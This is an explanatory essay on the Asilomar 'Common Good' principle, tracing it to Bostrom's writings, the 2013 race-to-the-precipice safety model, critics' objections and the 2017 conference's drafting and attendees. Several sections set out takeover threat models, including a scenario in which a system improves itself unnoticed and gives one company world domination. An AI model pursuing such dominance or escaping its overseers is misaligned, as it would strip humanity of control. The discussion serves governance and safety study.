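# The common good clause of the Asilomar AI Principles and its Oxford origin

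## What does the Asilomar common good clause say?

The Asilomar common good clause is the last of 23 principles for artificial intelligence that came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. In the official text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), it appears under the heading "Common Good". The first half of the sentence reads, "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and the second half reads, "and for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization." The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which convened the conference and still publishes the principles, is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks.

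The list has three parts. Principles 1 to 5, "Research Issues", concern the aims and funding of research and how research teams treat one another. Principles 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", cover topics including safety, privacy, the sharing of benefits and autonomous weapons. The last five, "Longer-term Issues", concern systems well beyond any that existed in 2017. Principle 19 is a caution against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, 20 and 21 are about planning for advanced AI and for catastrophic risks, and 22 would require strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves. Principle 23, the common good clause, is the only one that uses the word "superintelligence", which the list does not define.

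The words "only" and "and" give the sentence two conditions, and a developer has to meet both. A superintelligence that made everyone rich while enforcing the ideals of one sect would fail the first. Because the conditions attach to "developed", they apply before there is any system to deploy or profit to share. They don't limit who can build superintelligence, so a state or a company may do it if it builds for everybody. An alliance of ten countries that built for its own members would benefit more than "one state or organization" but would still fail the requirement to benefit "all humanity".

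The clause uses "should", whereas Principles 13, 21 and 22 (on privacy and liberty, on catastrophic risk and on self-improving systems) use "must". Treating the clause as a weaker commitment for that reason probably reads too much into the wording, since many people revised the text. The difference has no legal effect, because the principles are not legally binding, as Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who attended the conference, pointed out to Conn (2017) in *Joshua Greene Interview*.

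### The conference and its site

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to find out what vision for AI the field shared, if any. The 23 principles are those that at least 90% of the participants supported. The conference followed up a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico and ran from 5 to 8 January, straight after a workshop for researchers funded by the institute. The programme in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists economists, lawyers and ethicists alongside the heads of leading laboratories. It includes a three-hour session on superintelligence on the Saturday afternoon, titled "Science or fiction?" The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), gave one of the talks, then joined a panel with Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and five others.

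FLI chose the venue deliberately, according to Quartz. In February 1975, Paul Berg, Maxine Singer, David Baltimore and other biologists had held a meeting there about recombinant DNA, which scientists make in a laboratory by combining DNA from two distinct sources. They worried that somebody might accidentally make a deadly pathogen. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the meeting led to the research guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. That history makes the site a fitting choice for people who hope that scientists can set limits on their own work and that a government will then adopt them.

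The 2017 meeting resembles the 1975 Asilomar conference less than the shared venue suggests. The biologists in 1975 had voluntarily stopped certain experiments some months earlier, though they were able to carry them out, and were settling the terms for resuming them. Nobody in 2017 could build a superintelligence, so the people who endorsed the common good clause gave up nothing they were able to do.

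Blue and Hogan (2024) criticize this precedent, arguing that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) took over problematic aspects of the 1975 model, in which experts meet by invitation and write the rules for a technology that affects everyone else. FLI describes its conferences as invite-only. The 2017 meeting was in one respect more closed than the 1975 one. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* mentions journalists among those present in 1975, whereas FLI released talks from 2017 only with each speaker's approval.

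### Three terms from Bostrom

The clause is hard to follow without some vocabulary that Bostrom developed over the preceding decade and more. He was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and, as Oxford University Press notes on its page for his book, the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI was a research institute at the university that studied the long-run prospects of humanity and the largest risks to them; it closed in 2024. Four dates help to keep the texts apart:

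- 2003: Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it.
- 2014: *Superintelligence* appeared, with a "common good principle" in words very close to those of the later clause.
- 2017: the Asilomar conference produced the 23 principles.
- 2018: Bostrom and two FHI colleagues revised a paper on public policy for a world that expects superintelligence, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, whose first version predates the conference.

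In 2003, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no single person could, but they do not qualify either. They are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they are worse than an individual at many things. Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example. A superintelligence could be one computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom and colleagues later described it as an AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can also bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances across many sectors, much faster than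 people are used to.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other relevant areas that is large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The term comes from the 2014 book. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group through the chapter on it, and members tested the idea against historical cases. One proposed the Spanish in the sixteenth century, when a few hundred men twice brought down an empire. Another objected that the Spanish had a great deal of help from local rebels. The American atomic monopoly of 1945 also came up, and someone replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing to the German army. Grace's own comment is the most relevant to the clause. She wrote that the United States might have dominated the world that way, but that it was already a large fraction of the world, and a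 small group inside it would have found this hard.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the third term, singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.

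An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it, and a singleton is only one possible result if it does. States could also form a singleton by agreement, with none of them in the lead. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and Bostrom thought that a good one could prevent arms races and other coordination failures that a divided world might never solve. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because no neighbour would be left to invade it, outcompete it or take in its refugees, and it might last forever.

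### Why the first builder's intentions might matter

Suppose a company reaches roughly human-level AI some months before its rivals. It puts the system to work on AI research, and the system improves itself into a superintelligence before anyone outside notices. In 2003 Bostrom thought this last stage might take days rather than years. The superintelligence then invents things faster than anyone else can, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power without starting a war. The company now has a decisive strategic advantage. The system is serving the shareholders, as its owners told it to. Everyone else, including governments, gets only what the shareholders choose to give, and no court, competitor or army can make them change the instruction.

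Bostrom distinguished two ways a superintelligence could end up without goodwill towards people in general. Well-meaning programmers might get its goals wrong, or its creators might give it exactly the goals they wanted, for selfish ends. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in *Global Policy* a few months after Asilomar, calls these difficulties the control problem and the political problem. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions empowered by such AI to use it for the common good. The common good clause concerns the political problem. Solving the control problem alone would not protect people from the company in the scenario, and would arguably strengthen the company's position, since it could then rely on its machine.

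How seriously to take the scenario depends mostly on how quickly AI advances. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in Grace's reading group, agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as a special case. This was partly because a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs. If he is right and progress is gradual, the first builder's motives matter about as much as those of any other very rich company, and they matter to everyone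 only if the builder's lead is both large and sudden. In 2003 Bostrom called it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival. In his 2014 book he went further, saying that AI would likely move quickly past the human level once it got there.

Bostrom and colleagues allow that the world might do well to prefer a path on which some actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, because that actor could step in if, say, a cheap doomsday weapon became easy to build. The common good clause is compatible with this view. It rules out a superintelligence that exists for the sake of whoever holds the lead, but it doesn't rule out a lead or a singleton.

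### The clause beside Principles 14, 15 and 17

Three earlier principles cover similar ground. Under Principle 14 (Shared Benefit), AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under Principle 15 (Shared Prosperity), the wealth that AI creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Under Principle 17 (Non-subversion), the power that comes with control of highly advanced AI should respect and improve, not subvert, the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends.

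Greene told Conn that Principle 14 was basically another version of the common good clause's idea that the greatest power humans ever develop should not belong to whoever happens to get it first. He has a point about who should benefit. But Principle 14 covers every AI technology, including spam filters, and describes a goal to work toward, so no one breaches it by starting a project. Unlike the other three, the common good clause sets a condition on developing superintelligence at all.

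The company that built the system for its shareholders might also sell cheap and excellent medicine to billions of people and pay taxes that fund schools on every continent. It could then make a decent case under Principle 14 and a passable one under Principle 15. It would have no case under the common good clause, because it developed the system for one organization's benefit, and everyone else's gains are a by-product that the owners can withdraw. Similarly, a government might build a superintelligence to make its own country secure, and use it at home to run fairer courts and cleaner elections. Principle 17 gives little reason to object to that, at least on one reading. Hibbard observes in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that people disagree about what a healthy society is, which leaves that principle open to a wide range of meanings.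 The common good clause also has vague parts, such as "widely shared ethical ideals", but it clearly excludes a project for one state's benefit.

Principle 22 comes closest to the clause in another respect, because it also sets conditions on a kind of AI that might become superintelligent. But those conditions are strict safety and control measures, and a selfish builder could meet them all. The common good clause is the only principle on the list that names a single state or organization as the wrong beneficiary.

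## How did Nick Bostrom arrive at the common good principle of 2014?

In 2003, about a decade before he stated the common good principle, Bostrom already feared a superintelligence that served only its creators or their funders. His remedy then was to design the machine with philanthropic values and make friendliness its top goal. He thought that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He didn't think the exact division mattered much, because if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life. It mattered more that everyone got something than that the shares were equal.

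Bostrom cared so much about a superintelligence's initial goal because he expected it to last. An agent whose top goal is X will generally not change that goal to Y, since doing so would make X less likely. He used this argument to show that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but it applies equally to one built to serve a dozen shareholders.

The 2003 paper does not discuss rival projects, and it recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, and that having it early would help against other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. By 2014 he had worked out how rival projects might affect one another's precautions, and he counted less haste among the benefits of collaboration.

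### Yudkowsky's programmers and Bostrom's singleton

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) whose wishes a superintelligence should follow. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to help all humankind as a good friend would help Fred, by acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It should act only where these improved wishes agree. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one of 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement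 than steering the world towards one particular future.

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed Yudkowsky's reasons for the proposal. One was to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". Suppose a few programmers create an AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage. Anything they do next, including abandoning the project, changes the course of history. If they give the AI everyone's extrapolated wishes instead of their own, they share their influence over the future with all of humanity.

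A second reason was to give people less cause to fight over who builds the AI, since its builders would have no more say over the outcome than anyone else. Bostrom imagined a member of the Taliban debating a Swedish humanist. Neither would be happy with a compromise that let girls stay in school until ninth grade. Both might still agree to be bound by humanity's improved wishes, because each expects that people who knew more would share his or her view.

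Both halves of the later principle have rough counterparts here. "All of humanity" corresponds to the question of whose wishes count, and "widely shared" to the rule that the AI acts only where wishes agree. But Yudkowsky was specifying a goal for a machine, and he thought the technical problem was more pressing. Until somebody solves it, he argued, a designer's good intentions have no effect on the outcome, and arguing about them is like planning the victory party before the revolution. Bostrom's principle applies to people, who can adopt it before anyone knows how to write the goal into a machine.

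Bostrom's work on the singleton contributed a concern about extreme inequality. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition of the term and hoped to finish the paper over Christmas. In the note, published in 2005, he listed extreme inequality alongside arms races among the failures that a singleton could prevent. His example was a single state, elite group or individual that gains a decisive technological lead through superintelligence and takes enormous resources for itself. He added that such a winner might become a singleton anyway, but that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

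This treats the selfish winner as a coordination problem that the parties have to settle before any of them is ahead. The solution is also very demanding, because it requires a new supreme authority over the world.

### The race in chapter 14

The section of *Superintelligence* called "Collaboration" (pages 246–254) leads up to the common good principle. It starts from the race dynamic, which exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if there is no other project. Bostrom thought the Allies built the atomic bomb as quickly as they did because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close behind. He expected at least a mild race towards superintelligence and thought a severe one possible. The severity depends on how close the race is, how many competitors there are, how far they share the same aims, and what they believe about all this.

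If states are competing, a country that thinks it is losing might attack its rival's project, and the leader might strike first because it expects the attack. Company laboratories and academic teams would probably do far less direct damage to one another. But Bostrom thought their race might be almost as harmful overall, because most of the expected harm comes from competitors neglecting precautions. Hostile projects would also be less willing to share ideas about how to control the system.

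### A model of lost safety

The claim about precautions rests on a small game-theory model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Bostrom condensed into a box in the chapter. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

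A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. An organisation might not know its own capability, even if it knows its staff and budget well, because it may not know how hard AI is to build. Cutting corners helps a great deal when µ = 1, because the most capable possible team taking full precautions scores 0, the same as the least capable possible team taking none.

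Suppose both teams begin at full safety, so each has an even chance of winning and the winner's AI is sure to work. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which is worth about 0.01 to it. The extra risk of disaster only matters to it in the half of cases where it wins, so that risk offsets only about 0.005 of the gain. Both teams therefore have an incentive to cut safety, and they keep cutting until their safety levels reach 0.5. At that level, the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing disaster, so the extra chance of winning from another 0.01 cut is worth only 0.005, which the extra risk exactly offsets. This is a Nash equilibrium, a position where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

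This lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.5 at full safety to 0.25. Both would gain by agreeing to stay at full safety, but either could then gain more by breaking the agreement.

For any number of teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium is

s = µ / (e × n),

or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. With five teams instead of two, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because each team wins less often and so bears less of the risk it adds. If enmity drops from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five.

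Enmity is the part of the model that something like the common good principle could plausibly change. A team that expects a share of its rival's success loses less by coming second. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They thought there was little anyone could do about µ, which depends mostly on the technology. But a promise to share reduces enmity only if the other teams believe it, and nothing in the model would make them believe it.

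More surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay in front.

Bostrom overstates the results in two places in the book's box, where he presents more information as always worse and more competitors as always more dangerous. Neither is always true in the 2013 paper. If two teams have low enmity and capability counts for little (e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5), the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. If teams know only their own capability, but capability counts for much more (µ = 10) and enmity is higher (e =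 1), the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

### Is safety really a cost?

Grace (2015) found the book's account of the model unclear in *Superintelligence 28*, the reading-group session on this chapter. Bostrom describes safety precautions as a penalty on a team's performance, which makes it sound as if they had no benefit for the team. Grace pointed out that nobody would then invest in safety, even without a competitor. In reality, the winner has a strong interest in safety, since taking over a ruined world is worth nothing. She took Bostrom to mean a model in which racing teams usually have less safety than they would want, though not necessarily none.

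That describes the two-team case above, which ends at half safety, but not every case. If µ is zero, all teams are equally capable and the one with the fewest precautions wins. The only equilibrium is then zero safety, because a team that adds any precautions on its own loses to one that takes none.

Miles Brundage, who worked on responsible innovation, made a more basic objection in comments that Grace included in the session. He doubted that safety and capability trade off as the model assumes. Many AI researchers may care about safety for its own sake, and customers may prefer companies that behave ethically. If the field moves towards systems that work closely with people for long periods, safer systems may also be more capable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* similarly suggested that development teams might need to be safe in some respects to be effective in the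 real world at all. If so, the minus sign in c − s is wrong for at least some precautions, and competition would lead teams to take more of them.

Brundage thought the model was too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and prompting richer models. He believed AI was already in an arms race, driven by a mix of market competition and national security research that the model leaves out. He also thought "AI" was too broad a category to plan collaboration around, since the need for collaboration depends on what kind of system people are building.

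A member of the reading group replied that none of this changed where people should put their effort. Most of the value, the member argued, lies in changing policies where the incentives point the wrong way, and if customers happen to reward safety somewhere, so much the better. This is a reasonable rule for choosing what to work on, but the member assumed that the incentives in the race to superintelligence point the wrong way, which Brundage had questioned.

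### What collaboration would gain

Bostrom expected collaboration to reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, avoid violent conflict and let projects exchange ideas about control. He also expected it to spread the benefits more widely. A small project run by an altruist could also share everything with everyone, but sponsors usually want at least their own fair share, so more sponsors means more people who get one. A large collaboration is also likelier to include an altruist, to have personal ties to people outside it, and to work under public oversight. As the group grows, its members have to give up less to include everyone else. If 90% of people already belong, they can bring the remaining 10% up to their own level by giving up no more than a tenth of what they hold.

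Bostrom's moral argument for sharing is that whoever builds a superintelligence puts everyone on the planet at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so it seems only fair that those who bear the risk also get part of the gain. This argument does not depend on any belief in equality.

The argument from self-interest builds on the 2003 idea that a tiny share would be enough. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every living person. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. So a selfish competitor should prefer a deal that guarantees everyone a share.

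Bostrom admitted exceptions to this argument. A utilitarian who could fill each galaxy with happy lives would find a billion galaxies a billion times as good as one. People who want to top the rich list can't all be satisfied, however much wealth there is. A digital mind might use extra computing power to extend its life, so that great wealth would keep its value for longer than it does today. Even then, he thought most people would choose 2,000 extra years of life for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble is worth 3,000 years on average. The argument is strongest for people with ordinary selfish wants and weakest for those with very large plans, who may be over-represented among people trying to build a superintelligence.

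One complication was that more collaboration before superintelligence could lead to less afterwards. If AI advances very quickly and nobody has collaborated, the winner may form a singleton, which is by definition a highly collaborative order. Nations that built superintelligence together might instead keep the world divided by refusing to let the project rule. This did not trouble Bostrom much, because he thought the partners would probably permit a divided world only if they foresaw no catastrophe from it.

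### From a joint project to a single sentence

An international project would be the obvious next step, and Bostrom mentioned CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station as precedents. But the need for security would make this one much harder. The scientists might have to live in isolation, with a single vetted channel to the outside world, and he conceded that the necessary security might be nearly unattainable at present.

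A software developer in Grace's group had a different complaint. In his experience, small teams of excellent people in one office write the best software, and an international collaboration sounded likely to run late, go over budget and produce buggy software. Bostrom had partly answered this in the book. He used "broad collaboration" to mean that many people have a say in the project's aims, even if few do the work. He wrote that all of humanity could sponsor a project through the United Nations General Assembly and employ a single scientist. The developer suggested having one core team write the code and outside teams check it, which is compatible with Bostrom's definition.

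Timing was also an obstacle. Bostrom wanted collaboration to begin early, while no one knew which project would win, but a formal worldwide agreement looked hard to reach until many more people took superintelligence seriously and could see a route to it. Collaboration might also speed up progress, which could reduce safety. He therefore looked for something that needed no formal agreement at first and would not accelerate the research, and proposed a moral norm. It starts, "Superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity", and goes on, "and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals."

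Bostrom presented this common good principle as a starting point. It leaves room for commercial incentives. Under a windfall clause, for instance, a firm would promise to share with everyone only the profits above some very high threshold. Responsible people and organisations could adopt the principle voluntarily, and states could later write it into laws and treaties. He called the wording vague and expected that others would have to turn it into specific, verifiable requirements.

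The principle covers little compared with the argument that leads up to it. It doesn't mention racing, precautions or working together, so two projects could each sincerely intend to benefit all of humanity and still race. It could improve safety only by reducing enmity, since competitors who trust each other to share the benefits have less reason to take risks. One of Grace's readers thought this trust was unlikely to last. The reader predicted that everyone would support the principle before superintelligence exists, but that whoever gained an advantage would probably not share it, especially with enemies. In the reader's view, the only hope was to bind the projects together so early and tightly that no party could cheat.

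In his review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage called the principle a worthy one to instil in AI researchers but doubted that it was much of an advance, arguing that people had been asking for decades for values to guide the design and governance of technology. He also found the book short on practical proposals. For example, Bostrom recommended that competing teams invest in one another but didn't explain how this could happen in a market economy. Brundage's complaint about novelty is fair as far as the principle itself goes. Bostrom's main addition to the older demand was the race argument, which gives even a selfish developer a reason to want the norm.

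The reason is weaker if AI advances slowly. In his comments for the reading group, Brundage noted that many of Bostrom's proposals assume low "recalcitrance", Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. If progress toward advanced AI is slow and incremental, a secretive international project makes less sense. His objection weakens the case for the project more than the case for the principle, which is easy to adopt either way.

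In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, attacked the assumption of a sudden leap more directly. He argued that a machine that runs ten times as fast can do nothing a slower one couldn't do in ten times the time. He also questioned whether much greater intelligence brings much greater power, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule the world. He rejected the idea that people have to accept superintelligence. More than two years before the conference that produced the common good clause, he wrote that he would not object if restrictions "in the spirit of the Asilomar guidelines" on recombinant DNA stopped AI research far short of human intelligence. Bostrom's principle is compatible with such a halt but does not call for one.

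## Who drafted the Asilomar principles, and who signed them?

Bostrom had hoped that responsible people and organisations would adopt his common good principle voluntarily. In January 2017 FLI asked roughly 160 people to vote on a list of principles that included a very similar sentence. Some of them ran or worked for laboratories to which that sentence might one day apply. Several thousand people have since signed the finished list.

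### From a long list to 23 principles

The drafting began before the Asilomar conference. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats that AI creates, and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and possible simplifications, and condensed the list into a set of principles. They then surveyed the people due to attend, who suggested improvements and further principles. The organisers used the responses to produce what they call a "significantly revised list".

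At the conference, small breakout groups discussed the revised list and gave detailed feedback. They proposed several new principles, improved existing ones, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version, and 23 principles reached 90% support. FLI doesn't say what it did if two versions of one principle both passed, though presumably it kept the more popular one.

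The organisers might have had the common good clause on their first list, an attendee might have proposed it in the survey, or a breakout group might have written it at the conference. FLI appears never to have published the drafts, the rival versions or the vote on any single principle. Its index of further material, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, lists 14 posts and 15 interviews, and none of the titles refers to the clause. So there seems to be no public record of who proposed the clause, whether it had a competitor, or whether it passed with 90% or 100% support. The organisers also held the conference under what they called a "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement, which makes a public record of the group discussions less likely.

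The programme that Conn published lists two breakout sessions for the groups, from one to three o'clock on the Friday and at the same time on the Saturday. A group that went through all 23 principles in those four hours would have had about ten minutes for each, although FLI doesn't say how the groups divided the work. The session on superintelligence began at three on the Saturday, so unless the groups also met outside the timetable, they had finished with the common good clause before Bostrom gave his conference talk.

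FLI has rewritten its account of the principles at least once. The current text is dated 18 January 2017 but describes how influential the principles "have since become", so that wording must have been written later. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes part of an earlier version, in which the organisers hoped that the principles would provide material for vigorous discussion and "aspirational goals" for the use of AI. The current version calls them one of the most influential sets of governance principles and adds that they guide FLI's own work. People who signed in the first weeks therefore endorsed a list that its organisers had presented more modestly.

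### The organisers

FLI's account uses "we" throughout and credits no individual with any principle. The closest thing to a list of authors is the two committees Conn names. The scientific organising committee had seven members: Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Peter Norvig of Google; Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padua; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; Bart Selman of Cornell; and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. The nine local organisers, most of whom worked for FLI or had helped to found it, were Tegmark; two of FLI's co-founders, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark; its director of AI projects, Richard Mallah; two people who wrote for it, Ariel Conn and Tucker Davey; and Viktoriya Krakovna, Janos Kramar and Lucas Perry.

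Tegmark is the only person on both committees. He also opened the conference and moderated the panel on superintelligence. None of this proves that he or any other committee member wrote a particular sentence of the principles, because members may have helped run the conference or draft the principles without doing both.

At least one other organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), claimed a part in the drafting. CSER is a University of Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival. In *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), the centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, congratulated FLI on its leadership and wrote that the centre's researchers and advisers had "helped develop and agree" the principles. He did not say which ones. Jaan Tallinn, one of the centre's founders, was also connected with FLI and helped pay for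 the conference.

### Who was at Asilomar

The Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* puts the attendance at more than 100. Conn gives a better idea of the number by naming the people in the group photograph and those who missed it. Her two lists total 157 people, one of them unidentified, but omit at least two who were on the programme, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Rao Kambhampati, who represented the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

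The largest Western AI laboratories of the time all sent people, many of them senior. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman came from DeepMind, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark came from OpenAI. Google's attendees included Norvig, Eric Schmidt and Larry Page, and Yann LeCun came from Facebook. Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Baidu each had at least one person there.

Some of these people held different positions then, according to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017). Altman was president of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and had co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk. Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was a research scientist at OpenAI and had co-authored a recent paper on practical safety problems. Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, was OpenAI's director of strategy and communications.

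The academics included computer scientists from Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Montreal, as well as the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several lawyers. Several people worked on existing systems rather than hypothetical ones, including Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who had co-chaired a White House symposium on the social and economic effects of AI the previous summer. A few guests came from less related fields, such as the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

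The group was much narrower geographically. Nearly everyone on the programme worked in the United States or Britain, with a handful from Canada, Italy, Switzerland and Australia. The programme listed no African, Indian or Latin American institutions and only one Chinese institution, Baidu, whose speaker was Andrew Ng. Governments were nearly absent too. The policy panel had Jason Matheny from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and Irakli Beridze from a United Nations institute on crime and justice. The common good clause refers to "all humanity" and warns against development for "one state", but few states had anyone at the conference who could have commented on it.

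Patrick Lin, a philosopher who runs a technology ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he and many of the other participants already moved in the same circles. Some also shared a funder, FLI. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that all 37 teams funded in FLI's first round of grants had presented their research at the workshop just before the conference. The workshop programme names 25 people who gave talks as grant-winners. All of them are on the conference attendance list, and they made up about one in six attendees. Musk, Tallinn and the investor Alexander Tamas sponsored and attended the conference.

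FLI was consulting a group that it had partly assembled through its own funding, and that was probably more worried about advanced AI than the field as a whole. It would be unfair to conclude that FLI bought their agreement, because the grants were for AI safety research, most of it technical, and people who apply for such grants are likely to have cared about the subject beforehand.

### Bostrom and his colleagues at the conference

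Bostrom spoke twice that week. On Thursday 5 January he gave one of the talks on governance and ethics at the workshop for grant-winners. On Saturday he gave a talk at the main conference titled "Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem". The Future of Humanity Institute reported that he discussed his recent research on how the two problems affect each other, and the role of openness in AI development. The governance problem is roughly what he elsewhere called the political problem.

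At least six other members of FHI attended: Stuart Armstrong, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Eric Drexler, Owain Evans, Toby Ord and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Jan Leike appears on the programme under both FHI and DeepMind. Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist and co-author of Bostrom's paper on public policy, and Paul Christiano, who was about to join OpenAI, also attended; both were research associates of the institute. Bostrom, Armstrong and Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2013 race model together, were all there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposal Bostrom had discussed in *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace, who had led the reading group on the book, were there too.

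This was a large presence for a small research institute, and anyone who wanted to recommend Bostrom's principle to the breakout groups would have found people who knew it well. But nobody from FHI sat on either organising committee. FHI's report on the conference, unlike the one from Cambridge, does not claim any part in the drafting, and mentions the principles only to say that a number of AI researchers had signed them.

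### What 90% support means

If about 160 people voted, 90% support means that at most 16 of them declined to support a principle. FLI does not say how many attendees answered the final survey, so 16 is an upper limit. More than 20 people at the conference worked for technology companies or AI laboratories. If most of them voted, they cannot all have opposed the common good clause, which names a single organisation as the wrong beneficiary, because it would have failed. The same is true of the 25 grant-winners.

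The figure applies to each principle separately, so it doesn't show how many people agreed with the whole list. Everyone could have rejected two of the 23 principles, and if the objections were spread evenly, each principle would still have passed with about 91% support. If each principle had exactly 90% support and objections to different principles were unrelated, about 9% of attendees (0.9^23) would have accepted all of them. The true share was probably much higher because real objections tend to cluster. Someone who finds talk of superintelligence silly, for example, will probably dislike several of the last five principles. FLI's published account doesn't include the true share.

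A high threshold also favours wording that gives people little to disagree with. A version of the clause that said who decides which ideals are "widely shared", or who inspects the developer, would have been more contentious. The breakout groups may have proposed such a version, but a vote like this would tend to eliminate it. Bostrom had called his own wording vague and expected others to make it more specific, which is hard to do when a tenth of the participants can block any addition.

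People could also support the clause without believing in superintelligence. It sets a condition on developing such a system, so someone who thinks nobody ever will can accept it without giving anything up. The workshop programme shows that the participants had no common view on this. One panel asked whether people would ever build human-level AI, and another asked whether self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or not at all.

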